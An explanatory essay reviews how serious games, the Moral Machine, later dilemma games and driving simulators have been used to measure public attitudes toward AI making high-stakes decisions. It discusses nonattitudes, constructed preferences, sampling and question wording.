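# Serious games as a way to study public attitudes toward AI in high-stakes decisions

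## How a game can measure an attitude

A serious game is a game made for a purpose other than entertainment, such as teaching, persuading or collecting data. Researchers, artists and game studios have built serious games about artificial intelligence. The player typically faces a high-stakes decision (which treatment a patient gets, what a car does in a crash, how a government runs a service) and either chooses whether a machine should make it or tells the machine what to do. Some of these games run in a browser and take a few minutes. Others need a driving simulator or a room full of people playing government ministers. Most of them record players' choices, but those choices may not show what the public thinks about AI.

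A player's choices in a game may not reflect her attitude toward AI. Someone who hands a simulated hospital ward over to an AI might be acting on a stable, long-held view, but she might also be curious to see what happens, trying to win, or clicking because the game won't continue until she does. There is also often little data to interpret, because many designers set out to teach or provoke and published little about what their players chose.

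### To communicate, to educate, to collect data

The idea of serious games is older than video games. Clark Abt's 1970 book *Serious Games* covered mainframe simulations and pen-and-paper games for teaching. *Classifying Serious Games*, by Djaouti, Alvarez and Jessel, uses the term for software that combines a serious purpose with the structure of a video game, and relies on the designers' intent when the seriousness is in doubt. It compares two medical games. In *Trauma Center: Under the Knife*, the player is a surgeon who lasers dragon-shaped viruses off a patient's heart, while *Pulse!!* trains doctors on realistic cases. Only *Pulse!!* counts as a serious game, even if a teacher finds a use for *Trauma Center*. Gamification, by contrast, means adding game elements to an activity that is not a game (*Serious Games and AI*, Pérez, Castro and López, 2023).

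The framework that Djaouti and colleagues proposed has since become a convenient way to sort games by whether their purpose is to communicate, educate or collect data. Games that communicate include persuasive games, which combine information with an attempt to draw players toward particular attitudes (de la Hera, Jansz and colleagues, 2021, *Persuasive Gaming in Context*). Games that educate give players knowledge or a skill. Games that collect data have no lesson to teach, at least in principle. *E-polis* (Gazis and Katsiri, 2025) describes a platform game that stands in for a sociological survey of young people's political opinions. Players walk around a city, answer questions presented as quests, and watch the buildings change with their answers, none of which is right or wrong.

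Persuading players conflicts with measuring their existing attitudes, because a game that changes what players think is a poor way to find out what they thought before they played.

*Ensured Energy* (Simpson, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows what is needed to use play as data. Players of this Swiss game have ten turns, covering 30 years, to keep Switzerland supplied with energy. They build or expand power plants, import electricity, and propose policies that the simulated public may reject. Every option uses money or land, produces emissions, or loses political support, so none is best in every respect. On the fifth turn, each player must say whether to bring back nuclear power, a question the team included only to record a preference. The software stored these decisions, and a personal token linked them to each player's answers in a population survey.

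The sampling was unusually good for a game. The Swiss statistical office supplied the addresses of 6,000 randomly selected residents, of whom 2,164 opened the survey and 1,453 launched the game. Only 542 finished even one round, and 354 reached the last one, about 6% of the people invited. Those who played at least seven rounds had a median age of 40, compared with 51 for the rest, and people with little concern about the climate or little interest in politics were hard to reach. Simpson and colleagues have not yet analysed the in-game choices, which they say requires more players, so their findings so far are about who plays rather than what players prefer.

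### Attitudes, stated preferences and revealed preferences

The psychologist Louis Thurstone defined an attitude as the strength of feeling for or against an object, which can be a person, a slogan or an idea. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) takes this definition to be common ground among survey researchers. Here the object is an arrangement that gives an AI authority over a decision. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they rely on elicitation, which is any procedure that gets people to express an attitude or preference so that it can be recorded. A game is one such procedure.

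Economists divide evidence about what people want into stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what they do choose when they have to live with the result. A patient states a preference by ticking "I would accept a prescription from an AI" and reveals one by filling such a prescription and taking the pills.

Choices in games fall between stated and revealed preferences. They have consequences in the game but usually none outside it. Unless the game pays out real money, it is probably safest to treat them as stated preferences given in an unusually detailed setting. Both interpretations assume that the player had a preference before the game began, which survey researchers and psychologists have had reasons to doubt since the 1960s.

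### People without an attitude

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, found that people often changed their answers when a survey asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if they had answered by flipping coins.

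Converse's explanation was that some people hold a firm opinion that never changes, and everyone else answers at random. If six people in twenty have fixed views and the other fourteen choose between two answers at random, seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice, making thirteen consistent people in all. The evidence for this "black and white" model came from the third interview. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but in general they didn't. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted less well on the others, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds. Later writers called the random answers nonattitudes.

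Many political scientists disagreed. Pierce and Rose replied in 1974 that a person's answers can vary while the underlying attitude stays the same, so unstable answers do not prove that the person has no attitude. Others attributed the instability to vague questions. Smith, reviewing the dispute, thought both sides drew the distinction too sharply and preferred a continuum from no attitude to a settled one. But Smith also collected evidence that a good deal of ignorance goes undetected in surveys. In one 1978 experiment, 4.7% of respondents volunteered "don't know" when asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative. When the interviewer offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4% took it.

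A game that will not advance until the player chooses is like a survey question with no "don't know" option, because even players with no opinion must answer. The problem is worse here because the authority of an AI over hospital care has been a very remote subject for most people, and Converse found that answers were less stable on remote matters such as foreign policy than on jobs and familiar social groups.

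### Preferences built on the spot

Psychologists came to a related worry by studying gambling. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets played with 25-cent chips. Slovic describes a typical pair in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Each person first picked the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each.

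People picked the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who picked the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot, reversing their preference. This is probably because naming a price draws attention to the amount one could win, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When the researchers replaced money with prizes such as cinema passes, which are harder to convert into a price, the reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

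The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this result, but the reversals persisted. Slovic concluded that people often do not have a preference already formed, and construct one from whatever the procedure makes prominent. Simon and colleagues (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions.

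Random answers pull a result toward an even split, while constructed answers bias it in whichever direction the designer's wording, pictures and rules happen to push, and a larger sample does not correct that bias. Slovic notes that experimenters eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Many games also provide repetition and feedback, so a player may finish with a steady, coherent preference that did not exist before the game.

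None of this means that every recorded preference is hollow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the old literature to the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, and list four signs that a preference is real:

- it stays the same over time (researchers call the agreement between a person's earlier and later answers test-retest reliability);
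- it survives a change of wording;
- it predicts what the person does;
- it fits with the person's related attitudes.

A related check is convergent validity, the agreement between a measure and other measures of the same thing. Checks like these can change results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

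### Whether an AI should decide, how far, and what

Even a firm attitude is of little use to a researcher who misidentifies it, and games about AI tend to mix three questions. The first is whether an AI should make a decision that a person would otherwise make, which is a question about delegation. The second is how much the AI should decide. This is its level of autonomy, which ranges from none, through information and advice, to deciding alone. The third is what the AI should choose once it is in charge, which is a question about values. A person can have a clear answer to the third question while thinking the AI should never have been in charge.

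In a dilemma game, players make a series of choices between two harmful outcomes. This measures almost entirely what they think the AI should choose. In the Moral Machine, the best-known dilemma game, a player can choose an outcome for every crash and still believe that self-driving cars should not be on the road. Researchers who report the results as "attitudes to self-driving cars" confuse opinions about how the cars should behave with opinions about whether they should be used.

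People seem to care about delegation itself. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of general attitudes toward AI, argues that public reactions depend on whether handing over authority is legitimate as well as on how well the machine performs. It cites work in which patients resisted medical AI because they expected it to overlook what was unique about them. A more accurate machine might not resolve that concern. The paper also cites evidence that one person can hold both favourable and unfavourable attitudes to AI, which a single choice between "AI" and "human" cannot capture.

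Driverless cars are no longer hypothetical in some places. SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the system drives everywhere, in all conditions). No car had reached level 5 by late 2025, but Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver in 2020, and driverless taxis now operate in several designated cities.

Older studies asked people to imagine self-driving vehicles. Someone answering today may have ridden in one, so a difference between 2016 and 2026 results could come from a change in people's attitudes or in what they are picturing.

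### One question asked three ways

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people would let an AI set a patient's treatment. The question could take any of these forms:

- **Poll item.** "Hospitals should let AI decide which treatment a patient receives. Do you agree or disagree?"
- **Vignette.** "A 58-year-old woman has early-stage cancer. An AI that has matched specialists on past cases recommends surgery. Her doctor would rather wait. Who should decide?"
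- **Game choice.** The player runs a ward for ten simulated days, can pass any case to the AI, sees who recovers, and can take the authority back at any time.

A poll question is cheap to ask, and a pollster can put it to a random sample of the population and repeat it word for word for years, but it tends to be abstract. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a US survey on the moral standing of AI, most questions had to stay fairly abstract so that they would still make sense decades later, and the survey was too long to vary the wording systematically. Respondents therefore answer according to whatever "AI" means to them. In 2025 an Ipsos poll found Americans about evenly split on whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About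 AI?* describes a rerun of one of these polls on 500 US adults with follow-up interviews, and concludes that respondents were judging different things when asked about "AI". That is plausible, but the polls also asked different questions, and someone can worry about a product and still think it worth having.

A vignette specifies what respondents are judging by describing a short case. In a vignette experiment, the researcher randomly varies details of the case between respondents, such as the patient's age, the AI's record, or whether the doctor can overrule it. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers must come from the detail that changed or, in a small sample, from luck. This is the cleanest way to find out what changes people's answers. But respondents take the AI's stated accuracy on trust, and small changes in wording affect their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues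 cite the classic demonstration that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate".

A game unfolds over time and has consequences, so players can watch the AI make a mistake instead of being told that it makes them. The researcher can see when a player stops delegating to the AI, after which kind of error, and whether trust comes back, which a single poll answer could not show. An interactive story, a narrative that records the reader's choices and may change in response to them, does some of this with words alone.

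However, the designer decides how good the AI is. If it outperforms the player in nine cases out of ten, delegating is good play, and a high rate of delegation reflects the programming more than public attitudes. The assigned role can also influence the player's choices, since a player cast as an overworked hospital manager is given a motive to delegate. In Ensured Energy, Simpson and colleagues randomly varied the opening text, which told some players only to maintain supply and also stressed the shift to renewables for others. This allows them to measure how much the framing matters. Many games have only one story and one framing, which makes it impossible to separate the player's attitude from the effect of the role.

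### What games promise, and the trouble with validation

The usual argument for games is that they engage people, let them experience consequences, and encourage candour. Pérez and colleagues argue that play disinhibits people and lets them approach subjects they would find too sensitive in an interview. In *Eternagram*, Zhou, Hendra and colleagues (2024) observe that people answering surveys like to present their best selves and may be guessing at what the experimenter wants.

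Games do not always seem to engage people. In Switzerland, nearly two thirds of those who launched the game quit before finishing a round. Pérez and colleagues claim that people are more candid in games, but offer little evidence for this in what they describe as a non-systematic review. If people do speak more freely in a game because nothing in it is real, they may for the same reason make choices they would never make on a hospital ward.

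The weaknesses are better established. Pérez and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, academic experiments with serious games have small and biased datasets. Many rely on people who chose to take part, who may differ from the public, and a larger group of volunteers can be just as biased. Each game also usually needs its own validation. A researcher in another country can reuse a tested questionnaire with few changes, but evidence that one hospital game measures trust in medical AI does not carry over to another game with different rules, writing and AI.

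Eternagram, a game about climate change, is one of the few games whose makers compared players' answers in the game with their answers to a questionnaire. Players chat with Ryno, an amnesiac character run by the language model GPT-4, in a world wrecked by climate disasters. The dialogue includes nine questions about their attitudes. The 33 participants filled in a climate questionnaire three weeks before playing, without knowing what the game was about, and again afterwards. Their answers in the game correlated at 0.39 with the later questionnaire, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures rank the players identically. The correlation with the earlier questionnaire was 0.28, which was not statistically significant.

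Zhou and colleagues interpret this as assimilation, with players' attitudes drifting toward the ones they had expressed in the game. They also acknowledge that rewording the questions to fit the story may have distorted them. With 33 players, all under 35 and 25 of them men, the gap between 0.28 and 0.39 could easily be chance, so the data hardly support a drift. The clearer result is that the attitudes measured by the game agreed only moderately (0.39) with the players' answers to a questionnaire on the same subject right after playing.

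## Online dilemma games about self-driving cars

The Moral Machine, a dilemma game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put online in June 2016, recorded 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in its first eighteen months, compared with 33 players for Eternagram. With a sample this large, chance is a minor concern. It is harder to know what players were expressing through their choices, and the game's makers and critics have argued about this in print.

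### How the game came about

The game grew out of a set of surveys, as Edmond Awad, one of its makers, explains in the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*. When Awad joined MIT as a student in 2015, his adviser Iyad Rahwan and the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff were already surveying people about self-driving car crashes. A survey can vary only a few details of a crash before it needs more respondents than researchers can recruit. Rahwan suggested a website, which could vary many details at once if enough people visited.

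Besides collecting data, the team wanted the game to make the public notice that machines were starting to make moral decisions. Both aims required many players. To attract them, Awad says, the team kept text to a minimum and asked players fewer questions about themselves than it would have liked. The site drew so many visitors that it crashed constantly for the first few weeks. After six years, more than eight million people had played.

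### What a player sees

The player sees two pictures of what could happen after a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group. In the other, it swerves and kills a different group. The player is asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on the outcome she prefers. In an example from *The Moral Machine experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The scenario assumes that the car can identify everyone involved and that the deaths are certain.

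A session has 13 dilemmas. Each is a choice between two groups of up to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the dilemmas test six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. The software also randomises which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

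Awad and colleagues count about 1.42 million different pairings of groups for the six attributes. Each pairing can appear in 18 situations (two ways to assign staying and swerving, three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and three settings of the crossing signals), which makes about 26 million possible dilemmas. A player will almost never meet the same dilemma twice, so the game has no simple way to check whether her answers are stable.

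After the thirteenth dilemma, the player sees which character she spared most, which she sacrificed most, and how her priorities compare with the average of other players. She can share the results, which presumably helped the game spread. She can also play again, now knowing what other people chose. To check whether replaying affected the findings, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each player's first completed session, and the results hardly changed.

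### Who played

The decisions came from 233 countries and territories, in ten languages. Players found the site themselves and chose to stay, so the sample is self-selected. About 586,000 of them gave personal details. Only 27% of these were women, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this in the United States, where they could compare players with census data. They gave more weight to players from groups that were underrepresented by age, sex, income and education. Every preference kept its direction and rank except the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is only partly reassuring, because the method assumes that a 60-year-old woman who seeks out a game about self-driving cars thinks like the many who don't. The team itself calls that a strong assumption. It describes its sample as close to the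 tech-savvy, internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars, and warns policymakers not to treat the results as definitive.

### How the analysis isolates one attribute

Each dilemma mixes several attributes, so a single choice reveals little about a player's reasons. A player who saves two girls crossing legally might care about their age, their sex, the law, or keeping the car on course. The researchers separate these reasons with conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of a choice matters. The method relies on the dilemmas being randomised. The young are as likely as the old to be on the side that survives if the car stays on course, so a preference for staying on course cannot explain why players spare the young more often.

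Take 1,000 dilemmas that set young characters against old ones. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented data | Young spared | Old spared |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course saves the young (500 dilemmas) | 400 | 100 |
| Swerving saves the young (500 dilemmas) | 350 | 150 |
| Total | 750 | 250 |

Players spare the young in 75% of cases and the old in 25%. The effect of age is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect, because it averages over everything else that varied.

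The same clicks also measure players' preference for staying on course. They kept the car on course 550 times (400 to save the young and 150 to save the old) and made it swerve 450 times, a difference of 0.10 as a share of all choices. If the designers had always made staying on course save the young, only the first row would exist, and the apparent effect of age would be 0.60, partly because of players' reluctance to swerve.

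The real analysis needs some adjustments. For example, passengers cannot jaywalk, so Awad and colleagues compare passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals. They also assume that a player's choice does not depend on earlier dilemmas or on which picture is on the left. Estimates were very similar across all 13 positions in a session and both sides of the screen.

The size of these effects depends on the mix of dilemmas. The team later added some in which the two groups were alike, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. It expected that giving them equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. The average effect also does not show how many people hold a view. The effect of age would be 0.49 if 49% of players always spared the young and the rest chose at random, but it could also be 0.49 if every player leaned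 toward the young and sometimes gave priority to another consideration. The first possibility is Converse's "black and white" model again, and the average effect cannot rule it out.

### What the players chose

The table gives the nine effects. The last column follows from the one before it, since one group always dies and the other always lives.

| Players tended to | Difference in probability | Share of dilemmas (calculated) |
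|---|---|---|
| spare humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| spare more lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| spare the young over the old | 0.49 | 75% |
| spare legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| spare higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| spare the fit over the large | 0.16 | 58% |
| spare women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| spare pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| stay on course rather than swerve | 0.06 | 53% |

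Awad and colleagues propose the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussing machine ethics. The third, for sparing the young, conflicts with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. The analysis of "status" compares only executives with homeless people. Among characters shown alone, players spared criminals less often than dogs.

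The first row shows that players let the humans die in about a fifth of the dilemmas that set humans against pets. Some of them may have been following another rule, such as never swerving or always protecting legal crossers. Others may have been amusing themselves or not looking closely at the small icons. Effects were larger among players who opened the written descriptions, which suggests that the icons confused some of the others. The team discarded decisions that took longer than 30 minutes, but it listed no attention check or minimum time among its exclusions. Some of the clicks are therefore probably noise, which would make players' preferences look weaker than they are.

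Players' personal characteristics had little effect on their preferences. Among the 492,921 players who answered all the relevant questions, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

### Differences between countries

For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players, the team calculated the nine effects and put them on a common scale. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories France once governed. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster. Players in the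 Southern cluster were more inclined than others to spare women and fit people, and less inclined to spare humans over pets.

Some of the differences follow features of the countries themselves:

- In countries with more economic inequality, players favoured executives over homeless people more strongly.
- Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.
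- Players from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.
- The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more differently its people played (a correlation of 0.49).

Awad and colleagues take these correlations as support for the validity of their data, despite the self-selected sample. That seems fair, because random clicks would not correlate with income inequality. But the correlations do not show that players represent their country's population, and in poor countries the people who found the site may have been especially unusual. The differences between countries are also smaller than a map of three moral clusters suggests. The effect of age is roughly between 0.4 and 0.6 in most countries, so even at the lower end players saved the young in about 70% of the relevant dilemmas.

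### Sparing, buying and regulating

In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, players choose whom the car should spare, but they cannot say whether a car should have that power at all. The optional survey included four questions about attitudes toward machine intelligence, but Awad and colleagues did not use the answers in their paper.

The surveys that led to the game addressed acceptance more directly. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; final version in *Science*, 2016) reports six of them. The respondents were Americans recruited online for 25 cents each, and the researchers excluded the roughly 10% who failed an attention check.

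In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. Respondents to the third imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs.

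A fourth survey had people divide 100 points between crash rules. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted not to. Governments often solve such problems by making cooperation compulsory, so the last two surveys asked about regulation. Respondents disliked it, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring self-sacrifice and 21 with one. If people reacted this way in practice, such a law could delay the arrival of safer cars and cause more deaths than it prevented.

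These are stated preferences about a product that nobody could buy in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such early opinions might not last. Even so, they show that approval of a crash rule is a poor guide to whether people would accept the car. The same people can call the self-sacrificing car the most moral one, hope that their neighbours buy it, oppose a law that requires it and refuse to ride in it. A Moral Machine player sees the crash from above and is in neither of the groups at risk, so her choices are probably closest to the judgment about which car is most moral.

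### An option to treat people equally

The most damaging criticism of the Moral Machine is that players cannot choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a player who has to kill either the man or the woman cannot say that a car should ignore sex. Adding up millions of such choices may therefore show a preference for inequality that few players hold. They argue that if the game had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

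Their main experiment surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, recruited to resemble the national populations in age, sex and ethnicity. The survey had no pictures or crash scenes. Each question isolated one attribute and asked how cars should be programmed. About half the participants, selected at random, had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others also had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

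When participants had only two options, the majority preferences went in the same direction as in the Moral Machine. Most of these majorities disappeared when participants could also choose equal treatment. Support for saving children over the elderly fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, with 77.3% choosing equal treatment. On sex, 87.7% saved women when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives.

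The makers' answer, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), makes three main points. The first is that players who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves by deciding each dilemma on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This argument has some support, because something similar seems to have happened with sex. Women survived in only 56% of the relevant dilemmas, compared with 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's two-option question. When a question mentions only sex, even a slight preference decides the answer. In the game, the crossing signals or the position of the car can outweigh that preference. But the argument does not justify the result for age, because a player who wants equal treatment still has to pick someone, and the child is an obvious tie-breaker.

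Awad and colleagues' second point is that the wording made the third option more attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They note that the experiment could just as accurately have offered a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this problem. In their second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the supplementary figures and reviews the whole dispute.

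| | Moral Machine (calculated) | Two options | Chose equality, first wording | Chose equality, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the young | 75% | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more lives | 76% | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |
| Save women | 56% | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |

The wording mattered, but after the change a majority still wanted cars to ignore age, and nearly everyone wanted them to ignore sex. The second wording reversed the majority view on jaywalking, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obey the law.

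The third point rests on data the team had not published before. After their 13 dilemmas, players who agreed to answer more questions saw nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the slider positions for species, number, age and lawfulness leaned clearly toward the side players had favoured in the dilemmas. For sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the middle. The two sets of answers contradicted each other only on status, where players had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

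This is evidence that many players wanted age to count, but it is weaker than its size suggests. The sliders started at an estimate of the player's preference based on the choices she had just made, not in the middle, so a player who had saved children found the slider already leaning toward children. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-used one. The results are much the same when the analysis includes only sliders that players moved, though those sliders also started at the estimate. Paulo and colleagues add that people may not like to contradict what they have just done.

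The reply also correctly points out that the two methods are hard to compare directly, but this doesn't affect Bigman and Gray's strongest evidence, which comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups within their own experiment. The planned difference between the groups was the third option, and the result shows that changing the available answers can reverse a majority. The game makers' own data on status suggest the same about the game itself. The makers attribute the contradiction to an implicit bias that players would not want cars to act on. Players could also have formed the preference on the spot, using a briefcase or a shabby coat as a reason because they needed one.

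The meaning of "equality" is also unclear. Paulo and colleagues observe that participants could have understood it as ignoring personal features or as choosing at random. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considers personal features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants had to accept or reject the personal features as a set. Someone who wanted to spare children but was appalled at sparing the rich would also have rejected the second car.

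People prefer to save more lives whichever method is used, but their preferences about sex and status do not show how they want a car to choose. Age is the difficult case. People probably want a car to save the child if it has to choose by age, but whether most of them want it to consider age at all depends on how researchers ask.

### Is a game the right way to consult the public?

Awad says in the interview that many other critics thought a game was the wrong way to involve people in moral decisions, because they considered people on the internet too biased and too poorly informed about the issue. The philosopher John Harris objected most fiercely. In passages that Paulo and colleagues quote, he complains of unconsidered preferences "given instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game" and compares the project to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer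 they would prefer.

The makers reply that they never planned to program cars by majority vote. Awad blames headlines about crowdsourcing morality for that impression. He would use public opinion to break ties when experts disagree, as members of the German commission did, but would sometimes overrule it, for instance when people want to give priority to the rich. Bonnefon sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences. Awad expects people who have struggled with such choices themselves to trust the process more, though he cites no measurements of trust before and after playing.

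Paulo and colleagues side mostly with the makers. They argue that expertise doesn't guarantee better moral judgment, and cite research that found no evidence that philosophers' verdicts are less sensitive to wording and order than other people's. This is a good answer to Harris on who should be consulted, but it doesn't address his complaint about speed. A player who clicks through 13 fatal dilemmas in a few minutes gives a first reaction, and she might answer differently after a discussion or a night's sleep. First reactions are worth knowing, but a government that wants its citizens' considered views needs another method.

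Another common objection is that real cars will never face such dilemmas. Awad agrees, but says that they do distribute risk. Suppose driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, but 80% of their crashes involve cyclists. The game's makers call this the "statistical trolley problem", according to Inside Science. Over millions of manoeuvres, giving one kind of road user slightly more room means slightly more deaths among another. This is a convincing reason to study the subject, but a less convincing defence of the game, which presents only certain deaths and no risks. A player's choice to spare a child in a crash doesn't show how far they think a car should edge away from a school bus and toward a cyclist.

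### What later designs changed

Later researchers have moved road dilemmas into driving simulators and virtual reality. In *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southampton instead present different kinds of dilemma, in a game where the player operates a drone that puts out fires in a city. They believe questionnaires capture ethical preferences poorly because people are not fully aware of their preferences, which may also vary with the situation and change over time.

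The drone meets three kinds of dilemma, each tied to a school of moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism**, which favours the action with the best total outcome: two buildings are burning, one with many people inside and one with few.
- **Virtue ethics**, which is concerned with good character: rescuing people means flying into a place that could destroy the drone, such as a fireworks store.
- **Deontology**, which is concerned with rules and duties: the fire is in a restricted area such as an airport.

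At the end, the software estimates how closely the player's choices match each school and shows her the result. Unlike in the Moral Machine, the player acts within a continuing situation, and in two of the dilemmas she can hold back instead of choosing between victims. But her choices are harder to interpret. Someone who flies into the fireworks store may be brave, or may hold the utilitarian view that people matter more than equipment. Entering the airport could likewise show disregard for rules or a belief that the duty to rescue comes first. Because the player flies the drone herself, this game also doesn't measure whether she would let an AI decide.

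Nobody yet knows how well the game works. Deshmukh and colleagues published it as a demonstration, with no data on players' preferences, and planned to test it with real users and compare it with questionnaires. The comparison matters most because they justify the game by arguing that questionnaires are less accurate.

Researchers also use the Moral Machine's results as a human benchmark for language models. However, Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels of the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's choice.

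## Driving simulators and virtual reality

A Moral Machine player sees a crash from above and can think about it for several minutes. In a driving simulator, she sits at the wheel while the people she may hit get closer. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen et al., 2019) separates studies of moral judgement, which record what people say is right, from studies of moral action, which record what people do, and counts the Moral Machine among the studies of judgement. Simulators are meant to come closer to recording action, but what a driver does in the last two seconds before a crash may have little to do with her attitudes.

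### What a simulator adds

A simulator adds time pressure, a driver's point of view, bodily movement and a collision that seems imminent. The first two can change people's answers even on an ordinary screen. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted the Moral Machine's pictures to a crash that kills either one pedestrian or the car's only passenger. Among Americans with five seconds to decide, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with 30 seconds. People who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian less often (22.8%) than people who imagined being the passenger (32.4%).

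The effect of time is less certain than it appears from these figures. Frank and colleagues dropped about a quarter of their 807 participants, including anyone in the 30-second group who answered within seven seconds. That left slow deciders in the 30-second group and quick deciders in the other, and these people may differ in more than the time they had.

### The same dilemmas in a headset and in text

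*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 105 people at Osnabrück University in Germany, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and sat in a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane, and the driver had either four seconds or one second to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. The screen went black just before impact.

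In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a mistake. Drivers hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to choose and in 12.0% when they had one. Random key presses would hit it half the time, so a 12% error rate would be expected if about a quarter of the one-second choices were random.

The team then gave each obstacle a single "value of life" and tried to predict the choices from these values. A boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. The model converts the difference into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−0.64), which gives the boy about a 65% chance of being saved instead of the man. This method predicted 92% of the four-second choices and 81% of the one-second choices. But a cruder model, with one value for all humans, another for all animals and so on, did almost as well. Much of the accuracy probably comes from easy cases, such as a choice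 between a person and an inanimate object.

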